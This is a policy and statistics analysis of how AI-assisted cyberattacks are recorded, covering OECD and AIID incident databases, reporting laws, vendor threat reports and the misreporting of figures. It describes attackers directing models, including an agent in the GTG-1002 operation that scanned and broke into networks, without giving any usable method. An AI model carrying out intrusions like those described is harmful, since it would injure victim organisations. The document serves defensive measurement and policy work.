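The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates nearly all of this work in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process:

1. A news service groups articles about the same event and passes on those that mention AI.
2. Language models classify each event as an incident (AI led to actual harm), a hazard (it plausibly could) or unrelated, then check this against the individual articles.
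3. A model writes the title, summary and other details from three articles, chosen from prominent outlets.
4. The system compares the summary with the ten most similar existing entries, and a model decides whether to merge them.

The monitor was adding about 330 entries a month in 2025, far more than human editors could write, but the entries are of lower quality. For example, *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), the OECD's entry for GTG-1002, lists the AI system's task as "content generation", though Claude also ran scans and broke into networks. It doesn't record the attack stage or level of autonomy. At least three of its dozens of articles are about political bias in Claude, which Anthropic also posted about on the day it reported the attack. The classifier correctly labelled these articles as not describing an incident, but they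 stayed in the entry.

The OECD's newer reporting form has room for more information. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The table compares the most relevant ones with the codebook.

| Codebook field | Closest OECD criterion | Mandatory | What the criterion misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI involvement | How the AI system relates to the incident | Yes | Intentional misuse shares an option with overreliance. |
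| Role of the model | Task of the AI system | No | "Content generation" could mean an email or an exploit. |
| Human decisions retained | Maximum autonomy level | No | There is one value for the whole incident. |
| Observer | The submitter's relation to the incident | Yes | The submitter may be using someone else's data. |
| Attack stage | None | – | – |

The first row is the biggest problem for counting, because the value "overreliance and intentional misuse" could cover both a doctor trusting a wrong diagnosis from an AI tool and a spy using a coding agent to break into a ministry. A user would have to read the descriptions to tell the two cases apart.

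The autonomy criterion is much better. It has four levels, from AI that only supports a human to AI that acts with the human "out of the loop". GTG-1002 would probably get the highest level because Claude collected data without direction, even though a person approved removing the data. But the criterion and the incident date are both optional, so an analyst tracking autonomy over time could find both missing.

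The criteria don't include an attack stage because of how the OECD chose them. Perset and colleagues started with 88 criteria from four sources, none of which is a vocabulary for cyberattacks: an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, the AIID, a portal for product recalls and the monitor itself. They kept ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 others.

McGregor and Grosse defend leaving security details out of the common form because demanding attack documentation for a human rights or robotics incident could obscure what matters about it. They propose either an extension for security cases or a separate but compatible process. That is sensible, but the one field they name is for classifying vulnerabilities, so it mainly suits attacks on AI. An extension with only that field would not record what an attacker's own model did.

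### A vendor's report as one incident

*AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems*, which was added to the OECD's monitor in August 2026, summarises CrowdStrike's 2026 Threat Hunting Report. The report covers several state-sponsored groups and many operations, but the monitor counted it as one "AI incident". It treated CrowdStrike's 2025 edition the same way a year earlier, in *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Target Autonomous AI Agents and Enterprises* (2025).

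Both entries also mix attackers who use AI with attackers who target it. In the 2026 entry, some attackers use AI to exploit vulnerabilities quickly and others poison AI frameworks. The explanation for the label is also confused, because it refers to actions that "can lead to harm", which is how the OECD defines a hazard, and then cites harm that has already happened. The label doesn't clearly break the rules, though, because the OECD's definition of an incident includes a "series of events".

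The effect on a count can be large. Suppose a vendor's annual report covers 50 operations one year and 100 the next, and no newspaper covers any of them separately. The monitor adds one entry each year, so the number of entries stays flat while the number of operations doubles. If the vendor then switches to quarterly reports and still covers 100 operations a year, the monitor adds four entries a year instead of one, though the number of operations hasn't changed. If newspapers had covered ten of the operations separately, those ten would be in the database twice, once in their own entries and once in the entry for the vendor's report.

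AI incident databases can include warnings as well as attacks. The OECD's entry *Tech Giants Warn of Surge in AI-Driven Cyberattacks, Urge Global Cyber Defense* (2026), for example, is about an open letter from more than 100 companies.

The AIID avoids this by separating incidents from issues, a category for harms that have yet to occur or be detected. If a study reports a pattern without identifying individual events, editors file it as an issue. Any operation the study describes in enough detail can be an incident of its own. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that the AIID added this second tier because it had a backlog of submissions that didn't qualify as incidents but still showed where AI could do harm. Aviation and computer security databases have similar tiers. The OECD could apply the same rule by having its classifier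 first check whether an article describes one operation or summarises many.

### What news coverage leaves out

Both databases depend mostly on public sources, so an attack like Halden's would appear in them only if somebody made it public. The OECD says its entries are probably a subset of all incidents and calls them a useful starting point.

Atherton and McGregor expect the AIID to overrepresent English-language reporting, wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events. The OECD partly corrects for language and country by drawing on world news and ranking outlets within each country. Its GTG-1002 entry, for example, includes articles in Spanish. Ranking outlets doesn't help when the local paper never covers an incident, such as a break-in at a regional hospital.

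Prominent vendors are also more likely to be listed because they publish their own research. Anthropic is listed as a developer in Incident 1263 because it disclosed the operation. A provider that never looked for misuse would have fewer recorded incidents. The AIID guide warns users not to treat a company's incident count as a measure of its culpability or safety.

Novel attacks also attract more coverage. GTG-1002 has 34 reports largely because it was the first reported operation of its kind. One of them, AI News' *Anthropic details cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI* (2025), retells Anthropic's account, so the number of reports measures attention rather than the strength of the evidence.

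Repeated coverage can add extra incidents to a database, as well as extra reports. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events by mistake. Gambit published its technical report on the Mexican breach 45 days after its first blog post. Articles about the technical report could have produced a second entry for the same breach unless the similarity check caught the duplicate.

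The opposite problem, undercounting, will probably become more serious, because few newspapers will report that a criminal used a chatbot once most criminals do. Suppose AI-assisted attacks rise from 100 to 1,000 a year, while the share that reaches the news falls from 20% to 1%. The number of database entries would fall from 20 to 10, and a reader could conclude that such attacks had halved.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's data into 14 themes, including cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. If stories about cyberattacks double while stories about everything else triple, the share for cyberattacks falls. These shares are therefore useful for studying media attention, but not for planning how many incident responders an organization needs.

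Some of these problems may be correctable. TIME reports that Simon Mylius, who produced the AIID's MIT classifications, is working with the AIID and others on a way to interpret noisy media data using techniques from disease surveillance. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when more testing finds more cases. Confidential reporting could also record attacks that never make the news. MITRE launched a site for confidential reports in April 2025, though it too covers both attacks on AI, such as model tampering, and attacks using AI, such as voice cloning.

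### Linking AI databases to breach databases

The VERIS Community Database, a public collection of security incidents, includes attacks whether or not AI was involved, but VERIS has no standard field for AI. Breach databases like this one can supply a total number of attacks for a prevalence figure, though a biased one, but can't identify the cases that involved AI. AI incident databases contain some of those cases but lack the total, so linking the two kinds of database would help with both problems.

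The communities behind these databases have developed separately. *Position* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) describes a growing disconnect between AI security and established ways of disclosing vulnerabilities. Even AI incident databases are hard to combine. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) finds that the AIID and AIAAIC, another public repository of AI incidents, differ greatly in structure and detail.

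Linking an AI provider's report of an attack to the victim's breach record first requires a shared identifier. Matching by name fails when the victim is anonymous, as in most provider reports, and matching by date fails when one database uses the date of the attack and another the date of publication. Often only the provider can connect the two records. Anthropic notified organisations affected by GTG-1002, and such notices could include a reference number. The victim could give the number to its incident responder, who would add it to the breach record, and the provider could publish it without naming the victim.

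The databases also need to count attacks in the same unit. The AIID records GTG-1002 as one incident, but a breach database would normally record one for each organisation that lost data. The best unit is one intrusion at one victim, with a separate identifier that lets analysts group intrusions into campaigns. They can't split a campaign recorded as one incident into intrusions afterwards. The AIID's rule on campaigns already allows both kinds of record.

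Suppose an AI database has 40 campaigns from one year and a breach database has 2,000 intrusions. The ratio of the two, 2%, is meaningless because campaigns and intrusions are different units. If shared identifiers connect 25 of the campaigns to 60 of the intrusions, AI was involved in at least 60 of the 2,000, or 3%. The breach database should list the other 1,940 as "not examined" unless somebody looked for AI. The 15 unmatched campaigns show that the breach database is missing some attacks too.

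The last requirement is a common field for AI involvement, which the AIID could adopt without changing its core design. It already accepts taxonomies from outside groups, so a security organisation could contribute the codebook's seven fields as a new taxonomy. Coding old incidents by hand would be slow. Two people independently classify each incident for CSET, and the AIID's *CSETv0* page shows severity ratings for only 99 incidents. The AIID gives the slowness of manual coding as a reason for automatic classification, which can also apply a new taxonomy to old records. But a 500-character description rarely includes the attack stage, so a classification model would have to use the attached reports and would often label the stage "unknown".

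The AI Incident Database's editors may not see recording attacks that used AI as their job. The database lists its current users as system architects, product developers, public relations managers, researchers and the general public, but not incident responders. Its editors decide what to include using a growing set of rules instead of a strict definition because, according to the database, there are no clear lines between algorithms, intelligence and the harms they cause. That flexibility suits an archive of many kinds of harm, but a count of attacks can change when the rules do, so each record should include the version of the guide that its editor used.

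The OECD has a stronger reason to act soon, because two standards bodies, ETSI and ISO, are considering building on its framework, and Perset and colleagues warn that aligning reporting systems later would be costly. Splitting "overreliance and intentional misuse" into two options would be a very small change now. If countries first collect thousands of reports with the combined option, someone would have to reread each one to find the attacks.

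## What mandatory incident reports ask about AI

AI incident databases mostly record attacks that somebody chose to make public. Reporting laws could fill some of the gaps because they require companies to tell the authorities about incidents they would rather keep quiet. Cybersecurity laws require victims to report attacks, often within three days. These reports cover far more attacks than AI developers' reports do, but none of the main rules requires victims to say whether the attacker used AI. AI laws require some developers, who can see what their models did, to report incidents involving those models, but only when the harm is serious.

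### What victims report

The main incident-reporting rules are the EU's NIS2 directive and its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for finance, the UK's network security regulations, and two sets of US rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates what listed companies tell investors, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) will collect reports under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA).

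| Rule | Who reports what | Deadline | Recipient | Closest item to a question about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Larger organisations in listed sectors: significant incidents | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | National response team or regulator | "Type of threat or root cause", in the final report |
| DORA (EU) | Financial firms: major IT incidents | 4 hours after classing the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after noticing it, with two later reports | Financial regulator | "Threats and techniques used by the threat actor", with no AI option |
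| CIRCIA (US), not yet in effect | Critical infrastructure organisations: substantial incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment | CISA | The attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures |
| SEC disclosure rule (US) | Listed companies: incidents that are material to investors | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | SEC, in a public filing | Nature, scope, timing and impact |
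| NIS Regulations 2018 (UK) | Operators of essential services and some digital firms: incidents that seriously affect the service | 72 hours | Sector regulator | Nature and impact |

Halden Pumps falls under NIS2, which covers machinery makers of its size. If the theft of staff records makes the incident significant, Halden has to send an early warning within a day and a final report about a month later. The final report would correctly give phishing as the cause whether a person or a model wrote the email. NIS2 sets the minimum contents of a report and leaves much of the form to national authorities, so any of them could add a question about AI.

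A bank reporting under DORA chooses from a list of techniques that includes social engineering and data theft. It could mention AI under "other", but a bank that received an AI-written phishing email would correctly choose social engineering.

CISA already has a voluntary incident reporting form, which it revised on 9 November 2026. The new version uses ATT&CK terms and covers malware, social engineering, hacking and insider threats (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the agency wants to spot when attacks on different organisations belong to one campaign.

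CISA's draft *Prioritized Voluntary Incident Reporting Form Question Set* has 22 numbered questions, none of them about AI. Filers can select techniques from the ATT&CK matrix, including Query Public AI Services if the matrix is up to date. But the draft asks for techniques that the victim observed, and victims almost never observe that one. Filers who don't want to use the full matrix can choose from a simpler list that has only tactics. For industrial control systems and mobile networks, that list also omits Reconnaissance and Resource Development, the tactics that contain most of ATT&CK's entries for attackers' own use of AI.

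The draft handles unknown information well in some questions and badly in others. A filer can answer "There are no TTPs to report at this time" (TTPs are tactics, techniques and procedures) and return to the question later, and can give the date of first access as "unknown at this time". But the question on public health and safety has a single option for "No impact/Unknown Impact", so analysts can't tell which incidents had no impact and which had not been assessed. If a question about AI combined "no" and "unknown" in the same way, its answers couldn't be used to measure how common AI assistance is.

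Several of these rules are about to change, so this is a good time to add a question about AI. The final CIRCIA rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements. The European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under several laws, including NIS2 and DORA. In *Digital rulebook* (2026), the Council of the EU announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their negotiating position on simplifying cyber reporting. The existing duties still apply during negotiations.

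The UK government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. The bill would require a first report within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72, with copies to the NCSC, and it covers data centres and large IT service providers. It also covers incidents that could have disrupted a service but didn't, which matters for espionage because an intruder who copies files may never interrupt anything. The reporting duties start only when ministers bring them into force.

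Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of digital products have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. If an AI agent breaks in through a flaw in commercial software, the software's maker may therefore have to file a report in addition to the victim's. The maker usually wouldn't know whether a person or an AI found the flaw.

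### What developers report

AI law approaches the same attack from the model's side.

| Rule | Who reports what | Deadline | Recipient | What the report would show about an attacker's use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers: death, serious harm, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | National market surveillance authority | The link between the system and the harm |
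| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers: serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office | The chain of events and the model's part in it |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers: critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | A short description |
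| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers: safety incidents | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | A short description |

The first row matters least for cyberattacks. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which is separate from the cyber reporting proposal, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Even after those dates, a general coding agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, because that category mainly covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and safety components.

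The duty for general-purpose models already applies, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August. The voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic has signed, explains how to comply. A report under the code covers the victim or affected group, the model's involvement, and how inputs got past its safeguards. An analyst could fill in most of the codebook from such a report. The code sets a five-day limit for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", a category that includes theft of a model's weights and "cyberattacks". It is unclear whether "cyberattacks" means only attacks on the developer or also attacks that a customer carries out with the model. The AI Office could settle this with brief guidance.

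California's threshold is much higher. For a cyberattack to count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, a model has to carry it out without meaningful human oversight and contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Under the law, a report includes the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, but nothing specific to attackers. From 2027, California will publish anonymised annual summaries. These could show no cyberattacks for years even while criminals use models every day, which might falsely reassure readers who don't know the threshold.

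### GTG-1002 under the current rules

Nobody has published the names of the organisations that GTG-1002 broke into, but their sectors are known, which is enough to work out what each kind of victim would file if the same operation happened now.

| Organisation | Report | Recipient | Would it record Claude's role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU bank | DORA notification, if the incident is major | Financial regulator | Only in free text |
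| EU chemical company | NIS2 early warning and later reports, if the incident is significant | National response team or regulator | Only in free text |
| US listed technology company | Public filing, if the incident is material | SEC | Only if the company chose to mention it |
| US private chemical company | Nothing compulsory to CISA until CIRCIA takes effect | CISA, if it volunteers | Only in free text |
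| US federal civilian agency | Incident report | CISA | Only in free text |
| Anthropic | Possibly a serious-incident report in the EU | AI Office | Yes |

Most of the roughly 30 targets would file no report, because the attackers got into only a few of them. Anthropic wouldn't have to report in California either, since people approved key steps and there is no sign of harm on the scale that triggers reporting under SB 53. Its duty to report in the EU is uncertain because copying confidential files doesn't clearly fit the AI Act's list of serious harms. If the five-day reporting deadline applied, the AI Office would have heard about the operation in September 2025, roughly seven weeks before the public did.

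An EU victim's report and Anthropic's would go to different offices, and neither form has a field linking it to the other. NIS2 reports go to national bodies, which send ENISA anonymised summaries every three months, so ENISA couldn't match them to individual cases. The AI Office might learn the victim's name from Anthropic but wouldn't automatically see the victim's report. In the US, CISA could have an agency's report but no compulsory report from Anthropic. Anthropic was in the best position to connect its information with the victims'.

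Matching a developer's report to a victim's report by description would be slow. Suppose a national response team receives 600 reports in a month, 120 of them from manufacturers. A developer then reports an attack on "a European manufacturer" within a certain ten-day period of that month. If reports arrive evenly, 40 would fit, and the team would have to phone all 40 companies or guess which one the developer meant.

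A reference number in the provider's notice to the victim would solve most of this if both reports included it. This is the same fix as for linking databases. CISA already does something similar within its own system, where, according to Pogorelec, filers submit a malware sample on a separate form and use a CISA incident ID to connect it to the original report. Authorities in different countries could exchange lists of reference numbers before deciding whether they needed to exchange names.

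Even then, the matched cases wouldn't be representative of attacks using AI, because they would leave out attacks that used self-hosted models or providers that don't look for misuse. Authorities should therefore treat a match as good evidence of AI involvement, but treat a case without a match as "not examined".

### A question worth adding

A victim's form needs two main questions, with follow-ups that appear only when relevant:

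| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Did the attacker use an AI model in preparing or carrying out this incident? | Not examined (default); evidence found; examined, none found; examined, unknown |
| If you found evidence, what is it? | Notice from an AI provider; recovered prompts or chats; a program that calls a model; style or speed; other |
| Does the AI provider's notice have a reference number? | The number, or none |
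| Did the attacker target or misuse one of your own AI systems? | Yes; no; not examined; unknown |

The final report needs an "unknown" option, unlike the short form for a first report, because responders will have had a month to investigate. The last question separates attacks on AI, such as misuse of Halden's chat assistant, from attacks carried out with AI's help.

The question about evidence matters most. Suppose responders examine 200 incidents and report AI use in 80, but in 50 of those the only evidence is that the attacker moved fast or the code looked machine-written. A yes-or-no form would put AI involvement at 40%. Under the codebook's grading rule, a regulator would record the 50 as "unknown", leaving AI use established in 15% of examined incidents. The true share could be higher, but readers would know what the 15% was based on.

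Questions about AI don't belong in the first report. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues that governments should first decide what actions and decisions they need information for, and then set the fields and deadlines accordingly. By that test, the answers to questions about AI are rarely urgent. Halden would disconnect the clerk's computer and reset the passwords whether or not the attacker used AI. If responders find a malicious script or an agent's configuration file that could help other companies, they can already submit it as a technical indicator. The answers are mostly useful for policy and statistics, so they can wait for the final report.

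A final NIS2 report is due about 33 days after the victim becomes aware of the incident, but Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002 about two months after detecting the operation. A victim that learned of Claude's role from that account could already have filed its final report. Regulators should accept a one-line update after that, under the original report number. CISA's draft form already has an option for a supplemental report, and the agency's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024) have a section on such reports. Under the proposal, organisations would also have to keep information relevant to a report for two years, according to Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*, so investigators could go back to it if a provider's notice arrived late.

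The extra burden on one form would be small. CISA estimates that a response takes 30 minutes, including gathering the information. Leaving a default answer in place takes seconds. Repeating the questions on other forms would be harder. Healey quotes the US government's count of 13 forms and 10 websites for reporting incidents to federal agencies. Only three of the 22 agencies with reporting requirements accept another agency's form.

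Making the question compulsory could add to the duplication. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Proposes Sweeping Cyber Incident Reporting for U.S. Companies* describes a proposed exception for companies that send a substantially similar report to another federal agency, if that agency has an agreement with CISA. If CISA required an AI answer and the other agency didn't, companies might have to file twice. An optional question with a shared definition would avoid this, although it would get fewer answers.

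Legal privilege is a more serious obstacle. Companies often have their lawyers hire the response firm to try to keep its findings out of later lawsuits, but this doesn't always work. In 2020, a US court ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing it a forensic report by the security company Mandiant, even though the bank's lawyers had directed the work. A cautious lawyer could easily tell a client to answer "not examined" even when the response firm had examined the evidence thoroughly. A form can reduce the temptation by asking only for the type of evidence and not for the firm's report.

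Protection from disclosure also helps. Companies that report to CISA voluntarily can apply for protection under its programme for critical infrastructure information, and the proposed CIRCIA rule would protect reports, supplements and answers to follow-up requests. Companies are still wary. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, a law firm's alert reposted by Mondaq, describes objections that CIRCIA would gather sensitive information from victims and flood CISA with low-impact reports. *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that infrastructure associations cited AI threats in November when they asked Congress to extend the 2015 law on sharing threat information by ten years. That law protects companies that share technical indicators, so they would probably be less willing to hand over a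 recovered prompt if it lapsed.

Some victims will have the opposite incentive, to emphasize AI's role. A company that ignored a security update for six months would much rather tell customers that it faced an unprecedented AI attack. Forms should therefore never offer "AI" as a root cause, because when an AI agent gets in through an unpatched server, the root cause is still the missing patch. CISA's draft has a separate question about which vulnerabilities the attacker exploited, and victims should answer it even if they also report AI use.

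### Company threat reports

Most of what the public knows about attackers' use of AI comes from reports that companies publish voluntarily. These reports cover many cases that no law would require a developer to disclose, such as that of a criminal who used a chatbot to debug malware but never broke into anything. Companies can also publish them quickly, without waiting for a regulator to decide whether an incident was serious enough.

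Each company chooses which cases to report and what to count. Anthropic's mapping counted banned accounts, Microsoft's 2024 report described state-linked groups, and Google's 2025 table listed malware families. One group could have several accounts, write two malware families and appear in all three reports, so the numbers can't be added up. Readers also can't tell whether an increase means more misuse, better detection or a looser choice of examples. Companies also have commercial reasons to publish alarming cases, which show that the company is vigilant and advertise how capable its model is.

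A common format would leave companies free to write the narrative however they liked. They would attach a file with one record per operation, using the codebook's fields and the STIX extension, and a short summary containing:

- the period covered, and the number of accounts investigated and banned
- the rule for deciding which cases to include
- any change in detection methods since the last report
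- the number of victims notified, with reference numbers sent to the authorities but not published

The second and third items would take a company perhaps an hour to write, and they would do more to make the reports comparable than extra case studies would. The OECD's common reporting framework could record the general details of each incident, with the security fields added as an extension.

Companies would object, with some justification, that detailed records show attackers how they get caught. A published record can leave out detection methods and recent indicators, which the company can send privately to a national response team. Companies would also object that openness hurts their reputation, because a provider that reports 300 cases looks worse than one that reports three. Publishing the number of investigations beside the number of cases would help, since three cases from ten investigations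 would look different from three cases from 5,000.

The AI Office could encourage adoption by accepting the same file for serious-incident reports, so that developers would have to prepare each case only once. A developer unsure whether an operation like GTG-1002 met the legal threshold could then send the file and let the Office classify it.

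## Measuring trends and uplift from coded records

Companies do not yet publish their cases in a common format, so trends in attackers' use of AI have to be measured from figures that each company produces in its own way. The largest public dataset is Anthropic's mapping of 832 banned accounts, which covers the year to March 2026. Guru and colleagues found that 33% of these accounts posed at least a medium risk in the first half of that period and 56% in the second. How much of this rise reflects a change in attackers depends on how accounts got into the dataset and how Anthropic scored them.

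### How Anthropic built and scored the dataset

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The study includes only those banned accounts with enough detail to map to ATT&CK. Anthropic summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to ATT&CK version 18. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques and sub-techniques. The median account used AI for 16 of them.

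Each account also has an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

| Part | Maximum points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, threat intelligence about the attacker, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | A model capable of the harm requested, and an interface that lets it automate actions |
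| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

Security teams traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the risk score zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, so that a case with one part missing still gets attention. For example, a case in which someone builds working malware but has no known victim might get 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, for a total of 60 instead of zero.

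This is sensible for a team deciding which accounts to look at first. But the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, as Anthropic acknowledges. It also doesn't measure uplift, because an attacker can get up to 35 points for skill and clear intent, regardless of what the model contributed.

### Why more accounts reached medium risk

The 23-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. If half the accounts fell in each six-month period, its margin of error would be about seven points.

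Better detection is a more plausible explanation, and Guru and colleagues accept that it may have contributed. It can change which accounts enter the dataset. Suppose Anthropic bans 200 medium-risk and 800 low-risk accounts in each half-year. In the first half, it has enough detail to map 100 of the medium-risk accounts and 200 of the low-risk ones, so a third of the mapped accounts are medium risk. In the second half, investigators follow up every medium-risk case and map all 200, along with 160 low-risk accounts. The medium-risk share rises to 56%, although the mix of banned accounts hasn't changed.

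Better detection can also raise the score of an account that would have been in the dataset anyway, even if its behaviour is the same, because Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flag harmful requests, supply part of the impact score. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which uses some of the same data, lists the number of detection hits among the signals behind the risk rating.

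Small changes in the scores can change the headline share substantially. Most accounts were low risk in the first half and most were medium risk in the second, so many scores are probably close to the boundary. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a six-point rise in the average is enough to move the share from 33% to 56%. The average score for each half-year would be more informative.

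The best evidence that attackers changed their behaviour is that more of them asked for help with work inside networks. Account discovery rose 8.9% and automated exfiltration 6.2%, while the development of capabilities such as malware fell 12%. These changes all fit the shift Anthropic describes, but they are small. If 150 accounts used AI for account discovery in the first half, a rise of 8.9% would be 13 more accounts, which could easily be chance. The most common techniques hardly changed, and the median stayed at 16. Since the techniques changed so little, something else probably raised the scores, perhaps the way attackers connected the techniques, which Anthropic considers the main danger, or changes in detection.

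Lateral movement can't explain most of the rise. Only 54 accounts used AI for it in the whole year, whereas a 23-point rise would mean about 94 more medium-risk accounts if both halves of the year had the same number of accounts. Lateral movement is strongly associated with high scores partly because Anthropic's scoring gives it some of the highest weights. Some related findings involve very few accounts. Anthropic reports that remote services, such as SSH, were three to five times more common among the highest-risk attackers, but fewer than 12 accounts used AI for them.

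Claude grades each attacker's technical sophistication from their prompts and use of tools. Because this grade could be a weakness in the scores, Guru and colleagues recalculated them without it, and the ranking of accounts hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.96). Anthropic could test the trend in a similar way by rescoring a random sample of accounts from the first half with the classifiers it used in the second half and counting how many moved up to medium risk.

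Even a perfectly consistent score would cover only the attackers one provider caught. If many unskilled attackers moved from Claude to open models on their own hardware, the medium-risk share at Anthropic would rise without anyone becoming more dangerous. Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may well be true, but a share of banned accounts can't show it, because the share can rise while the number falls.

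### Verizon's analysis of the same source

Anthropic gave Verizon the first 11 months of data, covering 793 attackers. Extending the data to 12 months added only 39 attackers, compared with an average of 72 a month over the first 11. It's more likely that fewer of the latest accounts had enough detail when Anthropic closed the dataset than that misuse of Claude fell by almost half in a month. If so, the dataset's monthly totals are a poor measure of growth.

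Verizon adds that fewer than 1% of the 793 attackers, or at most seven, were rated high or critical risk. Anthropic's "medium risk or higher" therefore means medium risk in nearly every case.

To find out whether attackers use AI for unusual or common techniques, Verizon's analysts counted how many pieces of malware and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue use each technique. The median observation of AI use involved a technique with 55 known examples. Fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with one example or none, such as hiding malware in the firmware that starts a computer. Verizon concluded that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale techniques that defenders already know how to detect.

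This is good evidence of which techniques attackers ask for help with, but it provides little evidence of whether they invent new ones. Anthropic had to fit every action into an existing ATT&CK category, so it would have recorded a new technique under an old name. Verizon makes the same point and explains that "rare" means uncommon within the catalogue. The measure also covers each technique separately, so it would miss an operation like GTG-1002, where attackers combined familiar techniques in an unusual way.

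The two analyses also count observations differently. Verizon's rarity figure covers 9,897 observations and Anthropic's dataset has 13,873, a difference far too large to be explained by 39 extra accounts. Comparing the two totals therefore can't show a trend.

Verizon's most useful contribution is to compare AI-assisted techniques with its own breach records, which come from almost a hundred other organisations. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, but it was the way in for 16% of breaches, the same share as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. This is reasonable, but the share would also stay flat if AI improved the emails while companies improved their filters, or if breaches of every kind grew at the same rate.

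### How 31% became a figure about AI

Verizon found that attackers first got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, up from 20% a year earlier. This is Verizon's most widely quoted figure this year, and it excludes breaches caused by mistakes or by insiders misusing their access. Verizon coded the breaches in VERIS, which has no standard field for AI, so the figure does not distinguish an attacker who found a flaw with an AI model from one who bought an exploit on a forum.

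The confusion seems to have started with Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). It reported that 31% of breaches start with vulnerability exploitation "in an AI world", and said that "AI-detected vulnerabilities are in the news". A Reuters article the same day by Shepardson (2026), *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*, opened by claiming that AI-detected vulnerabilities had overtaken stolen credentials, but Verizon's count does not record who or what detected a vulnerability.

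Hackread went further in the headline of *Verizon DBIR*, claiming that AI had helped hackers exploit vulnerabilities in 31% of recent breaches. Within three days, ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, published a similar claim in *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Nobody had measured this figure, but people could now cite a government body for it.

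Verizon's own website contains a smaller mistake. According to the report, the median attacker in Anthropic's data used AI for 15 techniques, but the website's summary page gives this as "15%".

### What CrowdStrike's 89% counts

CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives an 89% rise in 2025 in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", whether or not they used AI in a given attack. In the headline of its press release, CrowdStrike (2026) shortened this to "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* then reported that the number of AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled.

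A chart in the full report shows increases of 16%, 88%, 109% and 134% in incidents involving four of these groups. One of the four is Fancy Bear, CrowdStrike's name for APT28, which used the LameHug malware. CrowdStrike found that LameHug was not meaningfully more effective than traditional malware, so it is a poor explanation for any growth in that group's attacks.

CrowdStrike's wording fits two calculations. For each year, the company may have counted the attacks by whichever groups used AI that year. Suppose nine groups used AI in 2024 and 17 in 2025, and every group carried out 100 attacks in both years. The count would rise by 89%, from 900 to 1,700, although no group attacked more often.

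CrowdStrike may instead have taken one list of groups and counted their attacks in both years. Its remark that most groups that adopted AI increased their attack volume suggests this. This calculation is better, but the list can bias the result. Analysts see more of a group that attacks more often, so they have more chances to catch it using AI. Groups whose attacks grew in 2025 would then be more likely to get onto the list, even if AI had nothing to do with the growth.

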